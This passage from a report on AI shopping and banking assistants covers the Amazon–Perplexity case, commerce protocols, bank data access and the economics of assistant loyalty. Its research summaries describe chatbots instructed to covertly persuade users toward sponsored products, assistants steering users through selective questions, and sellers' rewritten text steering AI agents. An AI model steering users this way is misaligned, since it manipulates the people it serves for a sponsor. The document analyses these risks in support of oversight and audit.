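The Ninth Circuit decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win its computer-fraud claims on the facts presented so far. It wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." It left open claims under other laws and noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

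In an earlier case, the data company hiQ persuaded the Ninth Circuit that collecting public LinkedIn profiles did not count as unauthorised access under the CFAA. LinkedIn then argued that hiQ had broken its user agreement, and the district court agreed. Ropes & Gray reports that the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent injunction.

Amazon's customers have also accepted its terms. In comments published with McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the legal blogger Eric Goldman asks whether the ruling leaves users themselves open to claims. He thinks a website should be able to refuse unwanted visitors, but worries about people having to check whether they have permission to visit each site. Closing a customer's account would be simpler for Amazon than suing her, but Amazon would lose her orders.

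On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider its bid to block Perplexity. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September, leaving in place an opinion that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

The case then continued in the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon says that what Perplexity told the appeals court was inconsistent with what Perplexity's servers did. If Amazon can show that those servers contacted Amazon's servers directly, the main reason for the August ruling would no longer apply.

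### Amazon blocks Muse

Amazon was blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, ten days after losing its bid for a rehearing. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon had asked Meta to remove Amazon's site from Muse entirely, citing security, privacy and transparency. Meta didn't comply. Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

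The block is consistent with the Ninth Circuit's ruling, which held that Amazon probably can't use an anti-hacking law against Perplexity but didn't order Amazon to serve Perplexity's users. Similarly, a shopkeeper may be free to turn away a customer's personal shopper even without grounds to call the police. Assistants would have a right of access only if a separate law or a contract required the retailer to deal with them.

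A site's owner can use a robots.txt file to list the pages that automated visitors should not read. Amazon has used one to ask two of OpenAI's crawlers to stay away, according to EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises*. The file isn't legally binding, and a crawler can ignore it. Blocking an agent's network address, demanding proof that a visitor is human or closing accounts works better.

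Muse is probably easier to block than Comet. It browses from virtual machines in Meta's data centres, whose network addresses Amazon may be able to recognise. Comet uses the customer's own computer and connection, so its requests look much more like the customer's own. Meta may also have a weaker legal defence than Perplexity, since the Ninth Circuit stressed that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon directly. Amazon would still have to show that Meta, not the user directing Muse, was accessing its site.

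Amazon can refuse assistants at little risk because many customers come to it anyway. PYMNTS reports that 59.7% of the most recent AI-assisted purchases ended on Amazon's website. A small, little-known shop would risk much more by blocking an assistant that might have introduced customers to it.

### Letting assistants buy on agreed terms

A shop that admits assistants needs to know which assistant is contacting it, what the customer approved and how the shop will be paid. Companies have published several protocols (shared technical rules) that cover parts of this.

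OpenAI and Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025 for the first ChatGPT checkout. The assistant sends the shop a list of items and a delivery address. The shop returns the total, including tax and delivery, and the user approves it. The assistant then passes on a payment token that works only at that shop and only up to a set amount. The shop charges the token through its own payment company and can decline the order. The shop remains the merchant of record, which means it charges the customer and handles refunds.

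In January 2026, Google introduced the Universal Commerce Protocol, which it developed with Shopify, Walmart, Target and others. Each shop publishes a description of what it supports, such as discounts or loyalty accounts, and an assistant uses the functions that both support. Here too, the shop is the merchant of record, and it can keep control of part of the checkout.

Google's earlier Agent Payments Protocol, from September 2025, provides proof that a user permitted a purchase. If the user is present, she digitally signs a record of the exact basket and price. If she wants the assistant to buy later without her, she signs limits such as "two concert tickets for at most $200". The bank and shop can check these records if she later denies agreeing to the purchase.

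Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, helps a shop tell an approved shopping agent from a hostile bot. The agent signs its requests with a cryptographic key, and the shop checks the signature. The agent can also tell the shop that its user is an existing customer. This partly restores the shop's ability to recognize customers, which it loses when assistants pay with one-off card numbers.

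| Protocol | Customer record | Payment | Disputed charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | The shop gets the order and delivery details, and the provider keeps the conversation | The shop charges a limited token through its own payment company | Usual card rules, with the shop as seller |
| Universal Commerce Protocol | The same, and the shop can connect a loyalty account | The shop's payment company, often through a wallet | Usual card rules, with the shop as seller |
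| Agent Payments Protocol | Signed records show what the user allowed | An existing payment method | That method's rules, with the signed records as evidence |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | The shop can recognise a returning customer | The shop's checkout and the card network | Usual card rules |

These protocols let shops keep the sale, the payment and the delivery record, a much better position than Chinese banks had with Alipay. But shops also keep most of the work of handling complaints. If an assistant misunderstands "a light jacket" and orders a pale one, the customer will probably return it to the shop. None of the protocols automatically makes the assistant's provider pay for the mistake or gives the shop a right to appear among the assistant's recommendations.

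### Access to bank accounts in the United States

American banks may have less freedom to refuse assistants than Amazon does. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law, gives consumers a right to electronic records of their accounts. The Act's definition of a consumer includes "an agent, trustee, or representative" acting for an individual. Congress wrote that definition long before AI agents existed, so it's unclear how much it helps an assistant's provider.

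The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) turned the law into detailed requirements in October 2024. If a customer authorised a company to receive her data, banks above a certain size would have had to give it her balances, up to two years of transactions and the details needed to make payments, free of charge. The company could have used the data only as reasonably needed for the service she had requested, and would have had to get her permission again every year.

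Even this rule would have given an assistant a right to data but not a right to act. A bank would have had to disclose that the saver had $15,000, but not to let software press the transfer button on its website. The payment details could still have helped another company pull the money out through the payment system, so this limit wouldn't have fully protected her bank.

Banks challenged the rule in court as soon as the CFPB issued it. Under new leadership, the bureau first asked the court to strike the rule down, then decided to rewrite it. In August 2025 it asked for comments on who counts as a consumer's representative, whether banks may charge for sharing data and how to protect that data. That October a federal court in Kentucky barred the bureau from enforcing the rule until the bureau finished reconsidering it.

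Without an enforceable rule, access depends on contracts. In 2025 JPMorgan Chase told data aggregators such as Plaid that it would start charging them for access. By November it had agreements with the aggregators that made more than 95% of aggregators' requests to its systems. JPMorgan argued that the traffic was costly and often unnecessary. In an internal memo reported by CNBC, the bank counted 1.89 billion requests in June 2025 and said that only 13% were initiated by customers for transactions.

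Such fees would fall most heavily on an assistant that constantly watches an account. Suppose each request cost one cent. Checking a balance every day would cost $3.65 a year, a large part of the $6 to $12 that a saver with $12,000 might gain from a slightly better rate. The same fee would hardly matter to someone moving from 0.5% to 4%. Data fees could therefore protect banks from frequent moves for small gains while doing little to stop savers from leaving accounts with very low rates.

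### Access in the European Union

The EU's second Payment Services Directive, the basis of the open banking rules described earlier, gives outside companies a clearer right of access to bank accounts, and banks can't insist on a contract first. To use this right, an assistant's provider would need a licence or a licensed partner. The directive generally covers accounts that people can pay from directly, so it leaves out many savings accounts.

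In June 2023 the European Commission proposed extending access to customer data on savings, investments, mortgages and many kinds of insurance, while letting institutions charge for sharing it. Much of the debate since has been about whether the largest technology companies should be eligible. Excluding them would directly keep out some assistants, but a large provider might still work through a smaller company that had access.

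European law also makes it harder for an assistant to make payments without the customer's involvement. Customers usually have to approve a payment with two separate proofs of identity, such as a phone and a fingerprint, although there are exceptions for small payments and trusted recipients. A bank may have to give access to an outside company it didn't choose, and if someone makes an unauthorised payment through that company, the bank normally has to refund the customer quickly. It can then recover the money from the company if the company was at fault.

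A public office can set its terms by law. The US Internal Revenue Service, for example, lets taxpayers authorise any person or company to see their records, but generally only qualified people such as lawyers and accountants may represent them. A similar rule would let assistants read a tax file and prepare a form, but not argue a claim.

### How strong is the security argument?

In September 2026 a group of banks warned about the fraud and customer data risks of AI assistants. If a criminal hijacks an assistant that has a customer's password, the bank sees a correct login and perhaps a normal device. Blocking every unusual transfer would also block many that customers want.

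The bank may also have to absorb the loss. American law limits what customers owe for unauthorised electronic transfers, but the protection is weaker if a customer gave someone else her login and hasn't told the bank to stop that person's access. It's unclear how this would apply to an assistant hijacked by a criminal. The customer never approved the transfer to the criminal, but she did give the assistant her password.

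These dangers are good reasons to ban password sharing, but not as good for banning assistants. A bank can instead give assistants access through an API, which keeps the password private and cuts off access when the customer withdraws consent. The bank can also let assistants read balances while asking the customer to approve transfers on her phone. Stolen data would still be a risk, because every assistant provider that stores bank records is another target for thieves.

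Institutions also have commercial reasons to raise security concerns, since assistants threaten Amazon's advertising income and the money banks make from customers who don't get around to switching. The terms an institution offers suggest which motive matters more. If security is the main concern, it should be willing to admit an assistant that identifies itself and uses a safe connection, and whose provider accepts responsibility for losses. Amazon initially complained that Perplexity was hiding its agent, but it asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse altogether. The request to Meta looks more like an attempt to protect Amazon's relationship with its customers, although Muse may also have had security flaws that justified it.

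Charging for data is harder to judge. A fee can cover the cost of safe connections and discourage companies from collecting more than they need. But it can also make a competitor's service unprofitable, and payment alone doesn't make the data safer.

### Building an assistant of one's own

Amazon has replaced its shopping chatbot, Rufus, with Alexa for Shopping. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026) reports that customers had to click an icon to use Rufus, whereas Alexa's answers appear by default when they type certain queries into Amazon's usual search bar. Customers can therefore get comparisons and suggestions without leaving Amazon or changing how they search.

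Keeping rival agents out helps Amazon only if shoppers go to Amazon first. Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* reports a February 2026 survey in which 71% of American adults online had used Google to search for products in the past month, while 54% had used Amazon. A few years earlier, Amazon had been the more likely starting point. Amazon has responded with Shop Direct, which shows products Amazon doesn't sell, and Buy for Me, an agent that can purchase some of them from other shops' websites. Amazon is asking other retailers to accept its agent while it keeps rival agents out.

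Walmart's assistant, Sparky, can serve customers inside another company's assistant. When someone chooses a Walmart product in Google's Gemini, such as cereal, Sparky takes over the basket. Walmart can then suggest milk and learn what the customer adds or removes. This gives Walmart back control over the end of the sale, but Google has already influenced whether the customer saw Walmart's cereal at all.

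Banks would find this harder to copy. People might use Walmart's assistant to fill a basket at Walmart, but someone looking for the best savings rate needs an assistant that will recommend other banks. A bank's own assistant can keep that customer by moving idle cash into a better account at the same bank, as JPMorgan's does. If it also sent customers to competitors, the bank would lose deposits through a service it pays for.

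### Why refusing together is difficult

Even if institutions would all be better off refusing an assistant, each may gain by admitting it. Suppose two similar banks have 100 customers each and earn 10 per customer before fees. Half of each bank's customers use the same assistant, whose provider charges 3 for every customer a bank serves through it. If only one bank admits the assistant, 30 of the other bank's customers move to it. If both do, neither gains customers overall. Their earnings are:

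| | Bank B refuses | Bank B admits |
|---|---|---|
| **Bank A refuses** | A earns 1,000, B earns 1,000 | A earns 700, B earns 1,060 |
| **Bank A admits** | A earns 1,060, B earns 700 | A earns 850, B earns 850 |

Whatever Bank B does, Bank A earns more by admitting the assistant. Bank B faces the same choice, so both admit it and each earns 850 instead of 1,000. The provider can later raise its fee to 6 before either bank would gain by dropping the assistant on its own. This is the *m*(1 − *d*) limit from earlier in the report, since 20 of a bank's 50 assistant users would stay if it refused the assistant.

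The temptation to admit assistants grows with the number of banks. If ten banks refuse assistants and one later admits them, that bank could attract 30 customers from each of the other nine and earn 2,740 after fees instead of 1,000. Even if it could handle only a third of those new customers, it would still earn more than before.

The example leaves out competition over interest rates, which would reduce banks' earnings further and benefit savers. It also assumes that customers leave easily. A bank whose rival has admitted the assistant does better by refusing if it would lose fewer than 15 customers. Amazon may likewise lose few customers by refusing, which would explain why it can hold out while smaller shops sign up.

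Banks can't simply agree to refuse assistants together, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to boycott a supplier or customer. Australian banks asked for permission to make a similar agreement over Apple Pay and didn't get it. Banks have more freedom to develop common security standards, and American banks already co-own Akoya, a network for sharing customer data. Such a network could spare each bank from negotiating alone, but competition authorities would probably object if banks used it to keep out all outside assistants.

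A government could set common terms instead, as India did for payment apps. It could cap data fees, require assistants to use safe connections, and make providers pay for losses they cause. Banks would then have less reason to fear that a rival had struck a better deal. They would still compete to have the assistant recommend their accounts, and these rules wouldn't stop a provider from charging for that recommendation.

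## Whose interests the assistant serves

If a commission leads the saver's assistant to choose the 3% account over the 4% one, she earns $120 less a year. Her new bank saves that money and can share it with the assistant's provider, while her old bank loses her low-interest deposit either way. How providers make their money therefore largely determines whether they or their users get what the old banks lose.

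### Assistants people bring and assistants shops lend them

In *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues distinguish AI agents by who supplies them. A "bring-your-own" agent comes with the user and works across sites, as when someone uses Claude to shop at both Walmart and Amazon. A "bowling-shoe" agent belongs to the site the user is visiting, like the shoes a bowling alley lends its customers. Amazon's Alexa for Shopping fits this description.

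An assistant that a shop provides needs no setup and can use the shop's own data and tools. But it may push the products the shop prefers, and the customer can't take it to a competitor. An assistant the customer brings can compare shops and remember her tastes from one to the next, though shops may restrict its access and she may have to pay for it. When customers bring their own assistants, shops save computing costs but learn less about those customers and have fewer chances to steer them.

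Shahidi and colleagues expect assistants that people bring themselves to match their interests better than those a shop provides. That is plausible where the shop's influence is concerned, but few people will build their own models, so a company supplies these assistants too. ChatGPT is independent of the banks whose accounts it compares, but not of OpenAI. Someone who asks Gemini which phone to buy is relying on an assistant from Google, which sells both phones and advertising.

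The chapter also considers how people will pay for assistants. Human agents often charge a percentage of the sale, partly because good ones are scarce and partly because a commission makes them work harder. Neither reason applies to software, which a company can copy for almost nothing. If more computing power improves an assistant's work, people may pay more when the stakes are high, such as when buying a house. Otherwise, Shahidi and colleagues expect assistants to be funded like search engines and social media, through free versions with advertising, bundles with phones or delivery services, and subscriptions. One of the five authors works for Amazon, but the chapter doesn't favour shops' own assistants.

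### How commissions bend advice

The economists Roman Inderst and Marco Ottaviani studied paid advice in a series of papers around 2010, mostly with financial advisers in mind. The advisers in these papers care about commissions, but also about whether the product suits the customer, because bad advice can lose them future business or lead to legal claims.

In a simple version, a customer can choose account A or account B, and only one of them suits her. The adviser thinks A is the right one with probability *q*. Good advice is worth *w* to the adviser, and the two banks pay commissions of *f*<sub>A</sub> and *f*<sub>B</sub>. The adviser earns more by recommending A whenever

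*q* > 1/2 − (*f*<sub>A</sub> − *f*<sub>B</sub>)/(2*w*)

With equal commissions, the adviser recommends whichever account is more likely to suit her. If *w* is 50, A pays 30 and B pays 10, the adviser recommends A whenever its probability of suiting her is above 0.3, so he may recommend A even when B is twice as likely to suit her. If *w* is 200, that threshold is 0.45 and the commissions matter much less.

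Bank B can respond by paying 30 as well. The advice is then unbiased again, but both banks pay 30 for every customer and have to recover it through lower interest rates, much as hotels recover booking fees through room prices. Commissions can therefore cost users money even when the assistant's advice is unbiased. They can also do some good, since a bank with low costs can afford to pay more and may win customers it can serve cheaply.

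In this line of research, how advisers get paid depends on what customers understand. Wary customers give less weight to advice from someone who earns a commission, so charging them a fee for impartial advice can be more profitable. Hidden commissions are profitable when customers believe that free advice is impartial.

### What the main assistants do about advertising and data

Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, collected the companies' official positions as of May 2026:

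| Assistant | Advertising | What the company says |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Below answers, for some users of the Free and Go plans | Ads are labelled and don't influence answers, but personalised ads may use past chats |
| Microsoft Copilot | Below answers | The whole conversation helps determine the ad, and an "ad voice" explains the connection |
| Google AI Overviews | Above, below and in some markets inside the summary | Ads come from Google's existing auctions |
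| Meta AI | No paid placement disclosed in chats | Conversations may be used to personalise ads across Meta's apps |
| Perplexity | None among its product listings | Advertisers can't pay to appear there |
| Claude | None | No sponsored links, advertiser influence or unsolicited product placements |

Qiu and Mei found no company that publicly offered to sell mentions inside the answer. Advertisers on ChatGPT bid for a space separate from the answer and pay per click or per thousand views. Relevance to the conversation heavily influences who wins.

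*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended ChatGPT's ads to 31 European markets in August. Ads are most common when people ask for product recommendations, appearing in 10–14% of those sessions. The paper also cites research that found ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Perplexity sharing consumer data directly with companies such as Meta, Google and TikTok for advertising and analytics. An assistant that shows no ads can therefore still send data to companies that sell ads.

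Much less is publicly known about commissions. A fee on each sale, like the one in OpenAI's abandoned checkout, gives a provider a reason to favour the shops that pay it, even if it shows no ads.

Company policies can also change. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) point out in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* that companies now experimenting with ads in chatbots earlier called the idea "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort".

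### Steering that users don't notice

Salvi and colleagues tested what could happen if a provider let sponsors influence the conversation. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to keep from a catalogue. The researchers had secretly designated a random fifth of the titles as "sponsored". Some readers used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

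| How the sponsored books were promoted | People who chose one | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top of search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's list, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| By a chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| By a chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| By a chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

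Putting sponsored books first made little difference, but what the chatbot said about them had a large effect, which was similar for all five models. Labeling the books as sponsored didn't significantly reduce this effect, which counts against the idea that disclosure makes customers wary.

The experiment shows how far a chatbot can move people's choices, but not how much harm this does. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse on average than the others, and readers lost little by following the chatbot's advice. When offered $1 in place of the book, people in every group kept the book about equally often. After they learned about the sponsorship, the share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion. A saver who ends up with a 3% account instead of a 4% one loses more than these readers did, but she can also check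 the rate.

Qiu and Mei also describe ways to steer a user without praising a product, such as changing how an answer frames a whole category, directing her towards a particular action, and shaping her tastes over months. An assistant might tell the saver that app quality matters more than interest, suggest she open an account today before comparing others, or gradually persuade her that switching banks is normal. They propose measuring influence as the difference between a product's chance of being chosen with the commercial intervention and its chance without it.

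*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) shows with simulated shoppers that an assistant can steer users just by choosing which questions to ask. Suppose a bank that pays commission has an excellent app and a poor interest rate. The assistant asks a saver whether she wants a good app, and she truthfully says yes, but it never asks how much she cares about the rate. A ranking that accurately reflects her answers will then favour the bank with the good app, even if the part of the system that ranks the accounts has no data on the commission.

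Users have some defences. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested twelve models that recommended sponsored products and found that a user instruction of about thirty tokens (word fragments), asking for a table comparing the options, stopped all of them from doing so, except when the sponsored products were harmful. Few people will add such an instruction unless they suspect they need it.

Outsiders will also find steering hard to prove. In September 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues put 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, three times each. ChatGPT stated a personal preference ("my pick would be...") in 79% of the answers that named a product, against 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. The products named often changed when the researchers repeated a question. For the same question, ChatGPT and Gemini shared only 5.4% of their cited websites on average.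 None of this shows that anyone paid for a recommendation, but a paid recommendation would be hard to detect among answers that already vary this much.

Suppose an assistant names a certain bank in 30% of its answers, and a payment raises that to 35%. By the usual statistical standards, an auditor would need about 1,400 answers from before the payment and another 1,400 from after it to have a good chance of detecting the change. The auditor would also have to rule out a model update as the cause. Collecting the answers more cheaply through the providers' APIs wouldn't solve the problem, because the APIs cited very different websites from the ones ordinary users saw.

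### What assistants choose when nobody pays their provider

Even a provider that takes no money from sellers may supply an assistant that others can steer. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested this with a mock shop, where an AI agent picked one of eight similar products on a page. The researchers randomly varied each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and labels, so any difference in how often the agent chose a product came from those changes. Each of the three models tested made almost 4,000 choices.

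For a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time, the results imply:

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Price 10% higher | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.3% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

Shahidi and colleagues predicted that rational agents would resist advertising and other nudges. The agents' penalty for sponsored products supports this prediction, but their response to the shop's "Overall Pick" label doesn't. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, that label was worth as much as a price cut of more than half.

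A product's position also affected how often the agents chose it. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the second or third column of the top row. Moving a product from the second row to the first offset roughly a doubling of its price with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, but an increase of only about 17% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling the agents to ignore position did little to change this. Telling them to put price first made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the shop's label.

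Sellers could also influence the agents. When another AI model rewrote one product's description without inventing any features, the product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the agent. Most rewrites made no significant difference, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points.

The study has no human comparison and no correct answer for each purchase, so it can't show whether people would have chosen better. But it does show that shops keep some influence over customers who bring their own assistants, because a shop can still decide what the assistant reads first and which product carries a label.

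These models are now old. In a later poster from the same project, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues name Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview and report the same general pattern: position effects that differ between models, a penalty for sponsored products and a large benefit from the shop's endorsement. According to the updated paper, agents have become better at simple tasks with one clearly best product.

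Newer models can also reason for longer before they answer, which seems to make them less influenced by a product's position. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models and found that position affected the final choice mainly when the agents used little reasoning. The agents also looked at more products than human shoppers do. Reasoning protects less against sellers' text. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026) found that such text could still steer Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at high reasoning effort.

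### When a platform sells the top of the list

Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated a marketplace and its sellers learning to exploit such biases. Tacit collusion usually means that competing firms keep prices high without an explicit agreement. Here it is "vertical" because it is between a marketplace and its sellers rather than between competitors.

In Affonso's simulation, six sellers offer products of different quality, and an AI agent picks one for the consumer. The platform decides how much weight its ranking gives to quality and to sellers' bids, which product gets a badge, and whether to show a decoy, a poor option that makes another look better. Sellers decide how much to bid and how aggressively to optimise their descriptions. The platform and sellers learn by trial and error over 20,000 rounds, without communicating, and Affonso repeated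 the simulation 100 times. The consumer's gain is the chosen product's quality minus its price.

| Who learns | Consumer's average gain | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, and the platform ranks by quality | 0.303 | |
| Only the sellers | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Only the platform | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Both | 0.191 | −37.1% |

When the platform ranked products by quality, sellers' promotion did no harm. Sellers with better products earned more per sale and could afford more promotion, so the best-promoted products also tended to be the best. Once the platform sold positions, weak sellers could buy the top ones, and the worst seller's share of purchases rose from 5.5% to 18.6%.

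The simulated agent is a formula, not a real model, and its settings drive the results. The top position adds 1.30 to a product's score, while the difference in quality and price between the best and worst products is worth only about 0.05. With no position or badge bias, an agent with these settings would choose almost at random, and the consumer would gain about 0.14, which is less than she gets when the platform and sellers exploit her agent. The simulated agent therefore makes good choices mainly by following an accurate ranking, and it has little else to guide its choices when the ranking is misleading.

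Real agents pay far more attention to price and ratings, as the mock shop showed. Affonso tripled the weight on quality and still found that the platform and sellers did more damage together than the sum of their separate effects. The simulated platform also earns money only from bids and never loses shoppers by serving them badly. The 37.1% is therefore a poor forecast for actual marketplaces. The result about rankings is more useful because it shows that sellers' tricks begin to hurt consumers when the platform decides to sell positions.

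### Shortlists and full delegation

An honest assistant can still leave someone worse off. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, model a retail platform whose AI knows exactly what each consumer wants and ranks products truthfully. Of the three products in the model, A is the best, B is in the middle and C is the most basic. The platform hosts two of them and earns commission on their sales, but the AI can also reach the third, which is sold elsewhere.

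The AI works either as an assistant, giving the consumer a shortlist of the two products that are best for her and letting her choose, or as an agent, selecting the single best product and leaving her only to approve the purchase. The difference matters because people comparing two products pay too much attention to whichever feature stands out. They give quality too little weight if the prices differ more strikingly.

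This can backfire. In a hypothetical example, a woman buying a washing machine gives quality only 70% of its proper weight when price stands out.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is worth to her | $1,000 | $850 | $300 |
| Price before AI | $600 | Not offered | $150 |
| Price with AI | $580 | $470 | $140 |
| Her true gain with AI | $420 | $380 | $160 |

Before AI, she compares A and C. A seems worth $700 to her, $100 more than its price, while C seems worth $60 more than its price. She buys A and actually gains $400. The assistant then correctly shortlists A and B. A is now cheaper and seems to offer a gain of $120, but B seems to offer $125. She buys B and actually gains $380, $20 less than before. An agent that chose for her would have bought A.

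Guo and colleagues call this the alignment paradox. It affects some consumers even while consumers as a group gain.

Sellers also change their prices in response to the AI. A shortlist may show product B next to product A for shoppers who care a lot about quality, and next to product C for shoppers who don't. B's seller charges both groups the same price. Cutting it to attract the second group would reduce revenue from every sale to the first, so the seller may keep the price high. An agent can also raise prices, because it gives quality its full weight, which lets the makers of better products charge more.

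The results depend on which products the platform hosts. Compared with hosting the same products without AI:

| Products hosted | With a shortlist | With full delegation |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | Both hosted prices fall, and the platform and consumers can't both gain | The platform and consumers can both gain |
| A and B | Hosted prices can rise, and the platform and consumers can both gain | Hosted prices can rise, and the platform and consumers can't both gain |

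The platform does at least as well by hosting A and B and letting the agent decide. But it may earn less than it did before AI, because some customers now buy from the outside seller. Consumers as a group can be better or worse off than before. The outside seller always gains, because it previously sold nothing through the platform.

This theoretical model leaves out the conflict of interest that matters most for the saver, because its AI ignores the platform's commission. It does show that full delegation, compared with a shortlist, can better protect people from their own errors if the agent is honest, but removes their chance to notice that something is wrong if it isn't.

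### The case for loyal assistants

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, argue that people need assistants that work only for them. They distinguish intermediaries that represent one side, as a lawyer does, from those that act between two sides, as a matchmaker does. Today's online platforms act between two sides but also serve their own interests. Kapoor and colleagues expect the same companies, or rivals hoping to replace them, to supply most AI agents. Those companies already have the users and the data, and they have large investments to recover.

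An agent advocate would instead act for its user alone, running on her own device or in an encrypted private cloud. It could browse a site for her and bring back what she needs without exposing her to tracking and targeted ads. It could combine several social networks in one feed, so she would have less reason to stay on any one of them. Buyers and sellers would still need a matching service, but their advocates could monitor it for unfair treatment and switch to another if they found any.

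Kapoor and colleagues discuss several objections. Platforms' own agents may be more convenient. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an AI agent is loyal. A company that starts out building advocates will face the same commercial pressures as other companies and may change course. Earlier attempts to decentralise the internet mostly failed. They reply that agents are different because a small company can build one that works across existing platforms without first persuading everyone's friends to switch. This is a good argument about social networks, but for shopping it depends on sites letting the agent in, so Kapoor and colleagues want regulators to stop platforms from blocking agents.

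### What loyalty would require

The money for a loyal assistant has to come from users or public funds. Muse's heavier users pay Meta $20 a month. At that price, a loyal assistant would cost the saver $240 a year, leaving her with $180 of the $420 she gains at 4%. A free assistant that steered her to the 3% account would leave her with $300. For this decision alone, the loyal assistant is the better deal only if it costs less than $10 a month.

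Someone moving $1,500 would earn $52.50 more a year at 4% and $37.50 more at 3%, so avoiding the steering is worth only $15 a year to her. But people use an assistant for many other decisions, and being steered on insurance or a mortgage could cost far more. If a loyal assistant costs extra, people with more money will be more likely to buy it. Only about 8% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay, and some of them have the Go plan, which can show ads.

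**Open models.** Kapoor and colleagues want capable models that anyone can download and run, because a company that depends on OpenAI's or Google's model could lose access to it. In 2025, they thought it would be some time before personal devices could run advocates, and they called for public funding of both models and computing power. Open models have improved a lot since then and can easily compare savings accounts.

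Open models protect users from a provider that changes its terms, but they don't necessarily serve users' interests. Two of the five models in the book experiment, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3, are open, and they promoted sponsored books about as effectively as the closed ones. The outcome depended on who wrote the instructions. Users who run a model themselves control its instructions, but most people would rely on a company to set it up.

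**Competition between providers.** Users could punish the provider of a disloyal assistant by leaving, particularly if they already use several assistants. Competition works less well when users can't see the disloyalty. In the book experiment, people rated the chatbots more highly than the search page, including the chatbots that were steering them.

Competition may also favour whoever is already ahead. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026) simulated ten users who chose among AI models and learned from which ones answered their questions correctly. In one market, the most accurate model ended up with 57.8% of questions, twice what its accuracy alone would justify, and a mediocre newcomer got 12%. But when the newcomer was the most accurate model, it quickly won 36%. The simulation had only ten users, and they could judge every answer.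 Someone with a savings account at 3%, by contrast, may never find out about one at 4%, so a newcomer that was more loyal to its users would have a harder time winning them over than one that was more accurate.

An assistant's memory of its user may be less of an obstacle to switching assistants than it seems, because rival providers want to win that user over. OpenAI has let people download their ChatGPT conversations since 2023, and in 2025 Anthropic added a way to import memories from other assistants into Claude. Users can also ask their old assistant to write down what it knows about them, then give the text to the new one.

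When a user switches assistants, a written summary can carry over facts such as a gluten allergy or a fear of lending risk, but the user has to set up connections to bank accounts, saved cards and standing instructions again. European data protection law gives people a right to move data they provided from one company to another, but regulators have interpreted this right as excluding what a company inferred from that data. Those inferences may be much of what makes the old assistant useful. They would also be the best place to look for signs that it was steering the user, such as a note that the user rarely checks prices.

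American investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty, so they may not put their own interests first and must disclose conflicts. An assistant that recommends a savings account or a washing machine generally has no such duty. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that agents could carry credentials certifying a similar one. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. OpenAI must now assess risks to consumers, submit to independent audits and give researchers access to data, but it doesn't have to recommend what is best for each user.

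A duty would be difficult to enforce by reading the assistant's answers, since they vary so much from one request to the next. Qiu and Mei's measure suggests a better test, in which the provider reruns a sample of conversations with all information about payments removed and reports how often the recommendation changes. Only the provider can do this properly, so a regulator would have to require it and check the records.

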